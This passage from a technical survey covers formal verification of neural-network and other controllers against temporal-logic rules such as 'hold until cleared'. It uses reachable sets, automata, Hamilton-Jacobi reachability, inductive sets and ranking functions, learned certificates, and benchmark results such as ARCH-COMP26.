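None of the experiments used the until operator, though the method accepts it. The cruise-control rule has a trigger, but no condition that must hold while the car restores the gap. Other experiments required a system to visit several regions in order. Checking took 78 seconds for two regions, 1,955 seconds for three and 2,369 seconds for four. When the researchers moved the last time window one step later, the tool correctly rejected the rule.

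For networks with smooth activation functions, Hashemi and colleagues prove that a rule holds from sampled points. They divide the starting states into cells, then compute the margin at each cell's corners and a limit on how fast the margin can change. If the smallest corner margin divided by that limit is larger than the cell's diameter, the margin must be positive throughout the cell. Otherwise they divide the cell again. In one test, none of the first 4 cells passed, half of the next 16 did, and dividing the other 8 once more completed the proof. The whole procedure took 90 seconds. It would never finish for a rule whose worst margin is exactly 0.

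### Signal temporal logic on reachable sets

Many other methods compute the reachable sets first and then evaluate an STL formula on them. Kochdumper and Bak (2023), in *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, give an example of a system that obeys its rule but that an earlier method of this kind rejects. The method translates the formula into conditions that each whole reachable set must meet, and the system's reachable sets don't meet them. The handover drone fails this method's check for the same reason.

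Kochdumper and Bak solve the problem by tracking which starting states and inputs lead to each reachable state. For the drone, the position at step 2 is the starting position plus the first two speeds. The verifier can compute which combinations put the drone in the zone by then and check only the others at step 3. This gives the same proof as the remainder method and extends to longer formulas. The tool refines its settings until it reaches a verdict, and returns a violating run if there is one. It handles only linear systems, so it cannot yet verify a neural controller, though Kochdumper and Bak say the idea also applies to nonlinear systems.

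*Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic* (Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto, 2025) checks nonlinear systems by marking each atom true if the whole set satisfies it, false if none of the set does, and undetermined otherwise. "A until B" is true if B is certainly true at some moment in the time window and A is certainly true up to then. If the result is undetermined, the tool finds the sets that caused this and recomputes only those more precisely. The test system was an oscillator without a neural network.

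Tighter sets would not help with the handover drone, because its sets are already exact. At step 2, the set [2, 4] contains both runs in the zone and runs that are still waiting, and the verifier has to separate them. Besset and colleagues also require A to be true when B becomes true. Every drone would break the rule under their definition, since no drone can be both below 3 km and in the zone. An engineer would have to change A to "x ≤ 4.5" before using this definition.

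Some newer tools attach probabilities to the sets. *pacSTL* (2025) computes a range for the STL margin from reachable sets estimated from data, and *StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, checks temporal formulas on sets with a probability distribution.

### The 2026 tool competition

A yearly friendly competition best shows what closed-loop tools can do with neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's round, in which four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) tried 12 benchmarks. The controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

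The specifications require a system to stay in, reach or avoid a set, sometimes in combination. For example, one aircraft must avoid another, and a quadrotor must climb to a given height and stay there. No specification has a triggered or nested until.

The closest example to an until is a navigation task in which a robot must avoid an obstacle for six seconds and be in the goal region at the end. This is stricter than "avoid the obstacle until the goal", because a robot that reaches the goal after four seconds and then drifts out fails this task. It is also easier to check with ordinary reachable sets, since all runs must be in the goal at the same moment.

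The organisers supplied two controllers for this task. They trained one by standard reinforcement learning and the other on whole sets of inputs at a time, which makes its output less sensitive to small changes in the input.

| Tool | Standard controller | Robustly trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result reported | 33 s |

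CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times faster than the standard one. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 640 pieces for the standard controller but only 25 for the robust one. A robust network keeps the reachable sets from spreading, which makes temporal rules much easier to prove. This is a good reason to train a controller for robustness if it will be verified later.

In two other benchmarks, the verdict depended on how the system was modeled. In the aircraft task, the pilot can choose among several accelerations after each warning, but some tools can't cover every choice and check a single strategy instead. For one of the starting climb rates, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the system when the pilot always chose the middle acceleration, and found a violation when the pilot always chose the worst. In a pendulum task, three tools verified a controller that acts every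 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, treats the controller as acting continuously, and under that assumption the pendulum broke the rule.

No tool solved the spacecraft docking benchmark. For 40 seconds, the spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that tightens as it nears its target. Simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's reachable set grew uncontrollably and it returned "unknown" after 95 seconds. JuliaReach could prove the rule only after its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

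Sasaki and colleagues blame the curved speed limit, the only nonlinear specification in the competition. That can't be the whole explanation, because CORA's sets grew too large regardless of the limit, and JuliaReach's proof for the smaller range used the same limit.

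## Checking triggered, repeated and sequenced rules with automata

The removal method suits a single until because a run that has reached B can no longer break the rule. A triggered until can start again with the next order, so the analysis must keep runs that have reached B and record which obligations each one still has open. An automaton with finitely many states keeps this record. It reads a trace one step at a time, and the atoms true at each step determine its next state.

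### From formula to automaton

The expansion law shows how to build an automaton, because it splits A U B into a condition on the current step and a condition on the rest of the trace. After reading a step, a verifier can therefore replace the formula with the condition the rest of the trace must still satisfy. For A U B, that condition can only be A U B itself, "true" (nothing more is required) or "false" (no continuation can satisfy the formula). These are the automaton's three states.

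- **Waiting** is the starting state. If B is true, the automaton moves to done. If A is true and B is not, it stays in waiting. If neither is true, it moves to failed.
- **Done** and **failed** are final, so the automaton never leaves them.

A trace satisfies the until if the automaton reaches done, and the weak until if it never reaches failed. The two rules share one automaton and differ only on a trace that leaves it waiting forever, which satisfies the weak until but not the until. The memory bit used earlier to model clearance is this automaton without the failed state.

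For the triggered until, always (R → (A U B)), the formula left after each step is the rule alone, the rule plus an open A U B, or "false". The automaton has a state for each, called idle, pending and failed respectively. It starts in idle and moves as follows.

| Current state | B is true | A is true, B is not | Neither is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle, and R is false | idle | idle | idle |
| Idle, and R is true | idle | pending | failed |
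| Pending | idle | pending | failed |
| Failed | failed | failed | failed |

A second R while the automaton is pending changes nothing, because the next B settles both requests.

Here is the automaton for "whenever ordered, hold until cleared" on three traces with two orders each. O means an order arrives, H means the drone is holding, and C means a clearance arrives.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 and after |
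|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace 1 | – | O+H | H | C | O+H | C | – |
| Automaton | idle | pending | pending | idle | pending | idle | idle |
| Trace 2 | – | O+H | H | C | O+H | – | – |
| Automaton | idle | pending | pending | idle | pending | failed | failed |
| Trace 3 | – | O+H | H | C | O+H | H | H |
| Automaton | idle | pending | pending | idle | pending | pending | pending |

In trace 2, the drone is moving without an order or a clearance at both step 0 and step 5, but only step 5 breaks the rule. The automaton can distinguish the two steps because it is in a different state at each.

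In trace 3, the drone holds forever and the second clearance never comes. The weak version of the rule accepts this trace because the automaton never fails. The ordinary until must reject the trace, so it also requires the automaton to be idle infinitely often, which is a condition on the whole infinite trace. Automata with this kind of condition are called Büchi automata, after the Swiss mathematician who introduced them in 1962.

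An automaton that checks two triggered rules together usually has a counter that waits for the first rule to be idle, then for the second, and then starts again. A trace passes if the counter completes infinitely many rounds. Requiring both rules to be idle at the same moment would be too strict, because a drone with overlapping orders might always have one order open.

### The product

The verifier runs the system and the automaton side by side. Each state of this product pairs a system state with an automaton state, such as "3 km from base, pending". Whenever the system moves, the automaton reads the atoms of the new state and moves too. The verifier can then check a rule about order by examining these pairs.

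| Rule | Question about the product |
|---|---|
| Weak until, single or triggered | Can any run reach failed? |
| Single until | Does every run reach done? |
| Triggered until | Does every run keep coming back to idle? |

The first two are reachability questions, so reachable-set tools can answer them for a fixed number of steps. The third concerns infinite behaviour. If the product is finite, the verifier looks for a reachable loop that never passes through idle, since a run could repeat that loop forever. A drone with real-valued position and speed may never repeat a state exactly, so for such systems a proof without a time limit needs a certificate on the product.

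A deadline avoids this problem. If each clearance must come within k steps of its order, the automaton can count the steps since the oldest open order and fail if that order is still open after k steps. The automaton then has k + 2 states, and the verifier again checks whether any run can reach the failed state.

Taking the product with the three-state automaton at most triples the number of states, but the number can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, as with the separate permissions for ten targets.

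Reachable sets cause a different difficulty, because one set can span two automaton states. For example, the handover drone's set after two minutes splits into "waiting, 2 to 3 km" and "done, 3 to 4 km". Under a triggered rule, the verifier can no longer drop the second piece, so it has to follow both, and each may split again. Merging all pieces that have the same automaton state limits the number of pieces but makes the sets larger.

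Larger sets can also produce pieces that contain no real run. Suppose a drone must switch on its transponder whenever it comes within 1 km of a border, and leave it on until a controller signs it off. The drone never comes closer than 1.1 km, so its transponder is off, but the computed set extends to 0.9 km. The tool then has to track a piece in which the drone has broken the rule, although no real run does so, and it returns "unknown".

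### Putting trained controllers in order

The most direct way to check a finished controller is to compute its reachable sets and see whether the automaton accepts the sequence of atoms they satisfy. Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros (2022) mention this option in *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives*, but they solve a different problem, using the automaton to find an order in which to run several trained networks.

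Each network is supposed to fly the vehicle towards one region and avoid the others. The method works regardless of how engineers trained the networks, and it does not assume that they succeed. It assumes that the equations of motion are known and linear, that there is no unpredictable disturbance, and that the task is co-safe, meaning that a vehicle can complete it in finitely many steps.

Every move between two automaton states becomes a reach-avoid problem. The vehicle must stay in states whose atoms keep the automaton in its current state until it reaches a state whose atoms move the automaton to the next one. The algorithm picks a possible next automaton state and tries the networks trained for the regions that lead there. A network passes if its reachable sets stay in the permitted area for some number of steps and the next set lies entirely in the goal. That last set becomes the starting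 set for the next move. If no network passes, the algorithm backtracks and tries another path through the automaton.

This test, like the strict test that the handover drone failed, requires every run to arrive at the same step. The requirement is necessary here because the resulting plan switches networks at fixed times. A vehicle that switched networks on arrival would not need it.

Wang and colleagues tried the method on a simulated aerial vehicle with six state variables. The networks had two hidden layers of 30 neurons each.

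| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Visit regions 1 and 2 in either order and avoid two obstacles | Verified: region 2, then region 1, in three steps each |
| Reach region 1 or region 2 and avoid two obstacles, with a poorly trained network for region 1 | Verified in six steps with the network for region 2 |
| Visit region 2, but not before region 1 | Not verified |

The poorly trained network had learned from 100 examples instead of 16,000. Its reachable sets never fitted inside region 1, so the method detected the problem and avoided relying on that network.

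The third task is the only one that fixes the order of two regions, and the only one that failed. On the way to region 1, one computed set lay entirely inside region 2. That set contains every position the vehicle could be in, so the network does violate the task, and the violation is not an effect of loose bounds. Another plan might still succeed. The algorithm does not try detours that would let the vehicle approach region 1 from a better angle, and it keeps the first network that passes a leg even if a different one would leave the vehicle better placed for the next leg. *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks* (2023) extends the approach to systems with random and unknown dynamics.

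### Whether any controller could do it

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability starts without a controller and asks whether one could exist. It computes a value function V(x, t), the best STL margin that any controller can guarantee from state x at time t, whatever the disturbance does. For an until with deadline T, the controller tries to maximise, and the disturbance to minimise,

max over s from t to T of min(B's margin at s, A's smallest margin from t to s).

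A computer finds V by solving a partial differential equation backwards from the deadline on a grid of states. The mission is feasible from every state where V is at least 0.

For a mission with several untils, a separate computation of this kind for each one is not enough. A drone with ten minutes of battery, halfway between two sites that are each six minutes away, can reach either site but not both, so checking the two goals separately gives the wrong answer. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this gap in the filter they use on orders translated by a language model. Their filter also replaces A U B with "always A" up to the deadline and "eventually B", which is stricter than the until, so it can reject a feasible mission as well as pass an impossible one.

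Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, solve the problem for targets in a fixed order by working backward from the last one. They first compute the states and times from which the system can still reach the last target. On the leg before, the system must then reach a part of the previous target from which the final leg is still possible. They repeat this step back to the start. If a drone arrives at its first site with four minutes of battery and twelve minutes still to fly, that arrival does not count. They prove that this procedure gives exactly the feasible starting states.

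For a co-safe LTL rule, Chen and colleagues choose a path through the automaton and treat each move along it as one leg. If one path fails, another may work. They say that trying every path is sound and complete when the automaton's only loops are from a state to itself. That claim seems too strong when there are disturbances. Suppose the mission is "A then C, or B then D", and the wind decides whether the drone ends up at A or B. The drone can always finish, but as with the handover drone, different runs need different cases. It cannot guarantee either path in advance, so both checks fail.

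*Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) proves a similar backward method correct for ordered targets if the constraints do not become stricter after the first target. This condition fails for a drone that may fly anywhere before its first target but must then stay in a corridor.

These are strong results for small systems. Chen and colleagues computed each of four examples in a few seconds, including one in which a spacecraft must inspect a docking site before approaching it. But the grids grow so quickly with each added state variable that their implementation handles fewer than six, which rules out even the simple aerial vehicle above.

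### Replacing the exact computation with a network

In *Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis*, Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026) apply the backward method to STL missions whose targets have no fixed order. Their tool, DeepSTLReach, turns each "eventually" or "until" into a target and a constraint, solves the problem for every possible order, and combines the feasible sets. The number of orders grows quickly, from six for three targets to 3.6 million for ten.

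One of their examples has real ordering rules. A robot must reach a goal within 20 seconds without entering either of two doors before it has the matching key:

((not door 1) U key 1) and ((not door 2) U key 2).

These rules use the ordinary until, so the robot has to collect both keys even if it needs only one door. The weak until would let it skip the key to the other door.

A network trained to reproduce the exact value function can save time. In a simpler scenario, the exact computation took 39.488 seconds and the network took 0.038 seconds, about a thousand times less. These times exclude training, which requires the exact solutions first. The network's only inputs are time and state, so it appears to work for only one mission on one map. It is useful for repeated checks during that mission, but if a commander changes the plan, the exact problem would have to be solved again.

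The guarantee does not hold for the network. Training penalises it for marking infeasible states as feasible, and its feasible set was slightly smaller than the exact one. But the penalty only reduces the average error on the training points, and there is no bound on the error anywhere else. The network correctly classified all 100 random starting states in a test, but a network that was wrong 3% of the time would still do so about once in twenty tries. Its mistakes would probably lie near the edge of the set, where few random states fall. The method also assumes no disturbances.

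Other researchers train a network on the differential equation, which avoids the grid and allows more state variables. *ConDR* (2026) points out that such a network is exact only in the limit where its error in the equation vanishes everywhere. Fitting the equation almost everywhere is not enough. An example is the equation |V′(x)| = 1 on a corridor one metre wide, with V = 0 at both walls. The distance to the nearest wall, which rises to 0.5 in the middle, satisfies the equation everywhere except at the midpoint, where its slope changes sign. So does the negative of this distance, which falls to −0.5. Yet the middle of the corridor counts as safe under the first function and unsafe under the second. According to *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026), errors at such kinks overstate safety.

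Both papers respond by training the network towards a cautious answer, which in *ConDR* means overestimating the set of dangerous states. This should make dangerous errors rarer, but it does not prove that the network's answer is cautious. A proof needs a bound ε on the network's error over all states. With such a bound, the mission is certainly feasible wherever the network's value is at least ε.

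### Checking a controller or building one

Even an exact value function does not immediately provide a controller that satisfies an until. The natural controller, which at every step takes an action that keeps the best achievable margin as high as possible, can postpone B for ever. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (So, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A system has two states, 0 and 1, can move to either at each step, and must eventually reach 1. Staying at 0 never lowers the best achievable margin, because the system can still move to 1 at the next step, so the controller can stay at 0 for ever even though every choice is optimal. The expansion law has the same gap, since it also lets every step pass the obligation to the next.

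The remedy is to give the controller the shortest deadline that still allows the best margin. When several "until" rules must hold forever, the controller works through them in turn and then starts again, much like the counter for two triggered rules.

The same paper turns the value function into a filter for an existing controller. The filter allows an action if the rule can still be satisfied afterwards, and otherwise replaces it. For formulas without "until", or with only bounded untils, the filter guarantees that the system satisfies the rule. With an unbounded until, it guarantees only that success always remains possible. In a demonstration, a small drone completed its task with a filter for the whole task, but got stuck or crashed with a filter for collisions alone or no filter. The value function covered a grid of cells, and a conventional controller flew the drone between them.

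In *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026) drop the automaton, which they consider cumbersome for systems with many variables. They prove that the value function of a complex task splits into a graph of simpler value functions, and use this structure to train policies for a team of drones and a four-legged robot. The theorem concerns exact value functions, so a policy trained this way still needs checking.

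Some projects aim to deliver a network that needs no separate check. In *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, Sun and Shoukry (2022) train networks that plan a robot's movements, with guarantees that extend to tasks and workspaces absent from training. In *Automated Synthesis of Verified Neural Network Controllers from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, O'Quinn and Taylor (2025) present a pipeline that turns LTL formulas into networks for uses such as critical infrastructure. They say the networks satisfy every safety and liveness property by construction. This guarantee can apply only to realizable rules, which excludes "hold until cleared" unless the engineer assumes that the clearance will come.

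Building a controller has clear advantages over checking a trained one. If a check fails, the engineer has to retrain the network with no assurance that the next one will pass. But an exact Hamilton-Jacobi computation can show that no controller could carry out the order, and from which starting positions the order would become possible.

A controller built from a formula may satisfy it in ways nobody wanted. For example, a drone that never moves satisfies the weak form of "whenever ordered, hold until cleared". An engineer who trains a network to deliver supplies and then checks the rule is less likely to get such a drone, because the training already rewards flying. Rules with assumptions are riskier still, because a drone can satisfy them by making the assumption false. If the rule is "if clearance eventually comes, reach the target", the drone can fly out of radio range so that clearance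 never comes. An engineer who builds a controller from a formula therefore has to specify everything the drone should achieve and ensure that it cannot influence the events in its assumptions.

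## Proving the rule with no time limit

The rule "hold position until cleared" has no deadline. A crew may wait ten minutes or ten days, and the drone should obey the rule the whole time. Tools that follow a closed loop step by step cannot guarantee this, because errors in their reachable sets build up. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug-delivery system, says this limits them to finite horizons. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a verifier published in September, still needs the number of steps to be fixed in advance. To prove the rule with no time limit, a verifier has to examine one step and show that the same reasoning applies to every later step.

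### No algorithm settles every case

LTL checking without a time limit is undecidable for the systems that Hosseini and colleagues study. Their proof uses a network with memory, in an environment that copies the network's output into the next state. Such a network can carry out any computation a computer can, so no algorithm can always tell whether its output will ever exceed a threshold.

Akintunde and colleagues had already published a similar theorem for networks without memory, but Hosseini and colleagues point out a mistake in its proof. The proof uses ReLU neurons to build a function with a jump, which is impossible because ReLU neurons are continuous and any finite combination of continuous functions is continuous.

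Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) still prove the theorem, in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, by simulating a two-counter machine, a simple program with numbered lines and two counters that hold whole numbers. Each line adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program of this kind ever stops. Schilling and Zimmermann build a network that takes the line number and the two counter values as inputs and outputs their values after one instruction. The surroundings feed the outputs back in, so the loop reaches the line marked "stop" exactly when the program does.

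The network has to recognise which line it is on, and it can do so without a jump. For line 5, for example, the function

ReLU(x − 4) − 2·ReLU(x − 5) + ReLU(x − 6)

is a continuous tent that equals 1 at x = 5 and 0 at every other whole number. Since the line number is always whole, that is enough.

Both halves of an until are undecidable even for a system this simple, with one known starting state, no disturbances and a network with six hidden layers. "Eventually stopped" is the liveness half, and "always not stopped" is a weak until in which B never holds.

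*Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) shows that no algorithm can always decide whether a linear system with a ReLU controller settles down from every starting state. Learning is not the cause, since *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) proves the same for model predictive control, a conventional method that solves a small planning problem at every step.

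Despite these theorems, many individual systems have proofs, and a sound method may find them as long as it can return "unknown" for the rest. The problem is also decidable for finite systems, as *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) notes for digital circuits. A drone's software stores numbers in a fixed number of bits, so a fully digital model of it is finite too, but six 64-bit numbers already give 2^384 states.

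If an exact bounded check is available, the verifier can settle some cases even for infinite systems by checking one step, then two, then three, and so on. This search will find any run that breaks the weak until, because the violation occurs after finitely many steps. It will also prove the until if every run reaches B by some common deadline. No search of this kind is guaranteed to work when the drone may have to hold forever, when B never comes, or when B always comes but with no common deadline.

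### A set with only one way out

The weak until needs a set S of states in which the drone is still waiting, with three properties:

1. Every starting state is in S or satisfies B.
2. In every state of S, A is true and B is false.
3. From every state of S, every possible next state is in S or satisfies B.

A run that starts in S can leave it only by reaching B, and A is true as long as the run stays in S. So every run satisfies A W B, no matter how long it stays there. A set like this is called inductive because the third property extends the guarantee from each step to the next.

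The handover drone from the bounded check advances between 1 and 1.5 km a minute and must report from the zone between 3 and 4.5 km. Here S can be [0, 3). From any position in S, the drone's position a minute later is at least 1 km and less than 4.5 km. If that position is below 3 km, the drone is still in S. Otherwise, it is in the zone.

The bounded method proved the same thing in three steps, so using the set gains little here. But if the zone lay between 300 and 301.5 km, the bounded method would have to check 300 minutes of flight, while using the set [0, 300) would still require checking only one step. The difference matters even more for a neural controller, because the solver has to analyse one copy of the network instead of 300.

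S is often smaller than the set where A is true. Suppose "holding" means staying within 1 metre of a post. A drone that is 0.9 metres away and moving outwards at 2 m/s is still holding, but the controller can't stop it before it passes 1 metre. S has to exclude all such states, and working out which ones they are is usually the hard part.

This proof, like the bounded one, fails with a model error of 0.2 km a minute. Both proofs hold despite this error if the speed is capped at 1.3 km a minute.

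### A number that runs out

To prove that B eventually holds, the verifier needs a ranking function, which assigns a number to each state in S. The number never goes below some fixed limit, and it drops by at least a fixed amount ε at every step until B holds. Since the number can't drop forever, B must eventually hold.

For the handover drone, the rank can be 3 − x, the distance left to the zone. It is positive throughout S and drops by at least 1 every minute. A drone that starts at 0 km has rank 3, so it must reach the zone within three steps. With the model error and the speed cap, the rank drops by at least 0.8 a minute, so the drone must reach the zone within four steps.

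The drop has to be a fixed amount. If a controller covered half the remaining distance every minute, the drone would be 3 km from the zone, then 1.5, then 0.75, and so on. The rank would fall at every step, but the drone would never arrive.

Together, the set and the rank prove the ordinary until, even when cases have no common deadline. For example, an order might tell the drone to hold for n minutes, where n can be any whole number. No single limit k covers every such order, but "minutes left" is a valid rank for all of them.

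For "hold until cleared", no rank exists if the commander may never call. This is the same problem as the unrealizable rule from earlier, and the engineer can prove only the set S. An assumption about the radio can help with the part of the wait after the commander sends the clearance. If the radio repeats the clearance every second and an enemy can block at most five messages in a row, the number of messages the enemy can still block is a rank.

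A triggered "until" rule requires the rank to drop only while an order is open. When the next order arrives, the rank may rise again because a new wait has begun.

### Loops in which B never comes

A lasso is a run that reaches a state, continues, and later returns to the same state, so the system can repeat the loop forever. If B is false throughout, this refutes both "eventually B" and "A until B". For example, a patrol drone that flies from waypoint 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1 without entering the handover zone may never enter it. The controller's memory must also return to its earlier contents, because a drone that counts its laps may behave differently on the tenth lap.

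If a finite system has a run that never reaches B, it also has a lasso that never reaches B. A system with real-valued positions may have no such lasso. For example, the drone that keeps halving its distance to the zone never reaches it and never returns to an earlier position. To show that the drone violates the rule, the verifier needs an inductive set that contains the starting state and no state where B is true.

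Hosseini and colleagues use a solver to search for lassos, but their printed algorithm has an error. It computes the set of states that waiting runs can be in at each step and reports a lasso if two of these sets overlap, even though the overlap may involve two different runs. The handover drone's sets at steps 0 and 1 are [0, 1] and [1, 2.5], which share the point 1 km. The algorithm would therefore report that a drone can stay out of the zone for ever, although every drone moves forward by at least 1 km a minute and so never visits the same place twice.

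In a correct search, the solver looks for a single run that visits the same state twice. Hosseini and colleagues define a lasso this way in their text, so their code may be right even though the printed algorithm is wrong.

### What each method can settle

Hosseini and colleagues list which operators each of their methods can handle. Any of the methods may also fail to find an answer.

| Method | always A | eventually B | A until B | B releases A |
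|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unroll a fixed number of steps | refute | prove | prove or refute | prove or refute |
| Search for a lasso | neither | refute | refute | refute |
| Find an inductive set | prove | refute | refute | prove |

The only way to prove "A holds until B" in this table is to unroll the system until every run has reached B, so the tool proves the unbounded rule by finding a deadline that works. It does not use ranking functions, so it could not prove the rule for a drone that must hold for however many minutes it is ordered to.

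No method in the table directly proves "hold W cleared" when the clearance may never come. In release form, the rule is "cleared releases (hold or cleared)". Unrolling can prove this only if the clearance always arrives within the chosen number of steps. The inductive method proves a release by showing that its second part is always true, but "hold or cleared" becomes false once a drone with clearance has flown off and the clearance message has ended. Adding the memory bit c turns the rule into "always (hold or c)", which an inductive set can prove.

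The tool looks for inductive sets in two ways. It can start from the initial states and keep adding the states that the next step reaches, until a step adds nothing new. It can also compute where the system could be after one step from any state, then after two steps, and so on, until all the remaining states are good.

Hosseini and colleagues tested this on a cart that has to balance a pole. The rule required that the cart always stay within 1 unit of the centre and that the pole's angle never exceed a limit. As printed, the formula limits the angle in only one direction. They tried angle limits of 4.5, 6, 9 and 18 degrees on three recurrent networks, with a search depth of nine steps and a time limit of 10,000 seconds.

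| Network | Result |
|---|---|
| One layer of 16 units | Broke the rule at every limit, found in two to three seconds |
| Two layers of 16 units | Obeys the rule for ever at every limit, proved in 5 to 12 seconds |
| One layer of 32 units | Proved at 4.5 degrees in 41 seconds, but timed out at 6 and 18 degrees |

Despite the timeouts for the third network, its first proof settles all four questions, because a pole that never leans past 4.5 degrees never leans past 6 or 18 either. An engineer with several limits to check might do well to try the tightest one first. The proofs cover unlimited time for networks with memory, and they can be quick, as they were for the two-layer network. But the cart starts from a single position with the pole upright, and the proof time does not grow predictably with the size of the network.

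A second experiment tested whether a pendulum eventually swings up to within a small distance of upright, with a search of up to 20 steps. Bound propagation alone settled none of the 12 checks. The smallest network, with two layers of 10 units, did worst, and three of its four checks ran out of time. The proofs came from unrolling and the refutations from the lasso search, so the refutations are only reliable if the code avoids the printed error. The rule is weak, because a pendulum satisfies it even if it swings through the top and falls down again.

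One experiment covers "always" and the other "eventually", which are close to the two halves of an until. Neither puts the halves together.

### Letting a network propose the proof

For a drone on a straight line, anyone can guess the set [0, 3) and the rank 3 − x. For a drone with six state variables and a neural controller, guessing is hopeless. A popular approach is to train a second network to be the certificate:

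1. Collect sample steps of the system and train the network until its output satisfies the conditions on all of them.
2. Ask a solver for any step of the model, sampled or not, that breaks a condition.
3. If the solver finds one, add it to the training data and train again. If the solver proves that there is none, the network is a valid certificate.

Abate (2025) calls the results "neural proofs" in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*. The training need not be reliable, because a bad certificate fails the second step. For the same reason, the candidate can come from any source. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026), for example, uses language models to propose ranking functions for proving that programs stop.

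The best results so far are for digital hardware. In neural model checking, a method by Giacobbe and colleagues, the system is a circuit with no learned component, and a neural network serves as the proof. In one example, a buffer repeatedly fills from 0 to 7 packets and empties again. The rule is that it must keep becoming full and keep becoming empty. While the buffer fills, the rank for "full" counts down from 8 to 1. When the buffer is full, the rank jumps to 14, the number of steps in a complete cycle, and the countdown restarts. A triggered until also allows this jump.

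The networks are tiny, with hidden layers of 8 and 5 neurons. Giacobbe and colleagues convert their weights to whole numbers so that the solver can treat the network and the circuit as one digital design. The first trained network needed correction from counterexamples in only four tasks. Checking took longer than training in 97% of tasks.

This first version had no inductive set, so the rank had to work in every state, including states the circuit never enters. The same group removed this restriction a year later in *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2025). Their worked example is an "A holds until B" rule. A six-bit counter starts at 0 and goes up by 1 at every tick. A is true while the counter is below 60, and B is true when it is exactly 60.

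The rank is 61 minus the counter, so it starts at 61 and reaches 1 when B arrives. When the counter is at 61, 62 or 63, neither A nor B is true, so a circuit still waiting for B would break the rule. The inductive set excludes these waiting states. The real counter reaches 61, but only after B has arrived. This example works the same way as the handover drone, except that it uses whole numbers.

A single network supplies both parts of the certificate. It outputs a number for each state. The states whose number is at or below a threshold form the inductive set, and within that set the number is the rank. The tool starts with a linear function and adds neurons only when that fails. Linear functions alone solved 48% of the tasks, and the full method solved 87%.

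The table compares the number of tasks solved within five hours each.

| Year and kind of rule | Tasks | Learned certificates | Best other tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, liveness | 194 | 180 | 156 |
| 2025, safety | 206 | 190 | 206 |
| 2025, liveness | 219 | 192 | 180 |
| 2025, safety and liveness together | 209 | 172 | 154 |

An "A holds until B" rule belongs in the last row of the table, where the new method was faster than every competitor on 61% of tasks and at least a hundred times faster on 43%. On pure safety, two older tools solved every task, but the learned certificates did not. Results also varied widely between circuits. On one serial-communication design, the method solved only 3 of 20 combined tasks, while an older tool solved all 20. The circuits are textbook designs, and Giacobbe and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to industrial ones.

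These tools could be useful in a system with a neural controller, even though they don't verify the controller itself. The authorisation gate described earlier is conventional digital logic, and the tools accept "no firing until authorised" as a rule.

### Proofs for an outsider

A system's owner can also use a certificate to prove that the system obeys a rule without revealing its design. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) combines ranking functions with zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that show a statement is true without revealing why. The owner publishes the rule, the ranking function and a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the secret design without disclosing it. An outsider can then check that the committed design obeys the rule.

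In two hours, the method handled systems of about 4,000 states with no special structure, and systems of about two million states if simple linear rules described them. One benchmark is the handshake that opens an internet connection. The sender retries up to three times, waiting longer each time, and must not get stuck forever.

In arms control, where rival states distrust each other, a state could use this method to let a rival check that its launch protocol requires an authorisation, without handing over the protocol. The rival still could not tell whether the weapons in the field run that protocol, and the public ranking function may reveal part of the design. Berrang and colleagues leave the choice of a safe certificate to the user and call a systematic solution an open problem. Their systems contain no learned components.

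### Certificates for trained controllers

When the system is a neural controller with real physics, the solver has to reason about two networks at once, the controller and the certificate. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, do this for a reach-avoid rule. They train one function V that has to meet three conditions, for some numbers α > β and ε > 0:

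- V is at most β in every starting state.
- From every state outside the goal where V is at most β, V drops by at least ε in one step.
- V is at least α in every forbidden state.

The states where V is at most β form the inductive set, and V is the rank. If the forbidden states for the handover drone are those beyond 4.5 km, then V can be 3 − x up to 4.5 km and 4 beyond it, with β = 3, α = 4 and ε = 1.

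The conditions don't restrict the system once it is in the goal, so they prove exactly "(not forbidden) until goal". Mandal and colleagues define their task more strictly, as never entering a forbidden state, even after reaching the goal. Their conditions guarantee this only if the run ends at the goal, as it does when a spacecraft docks.

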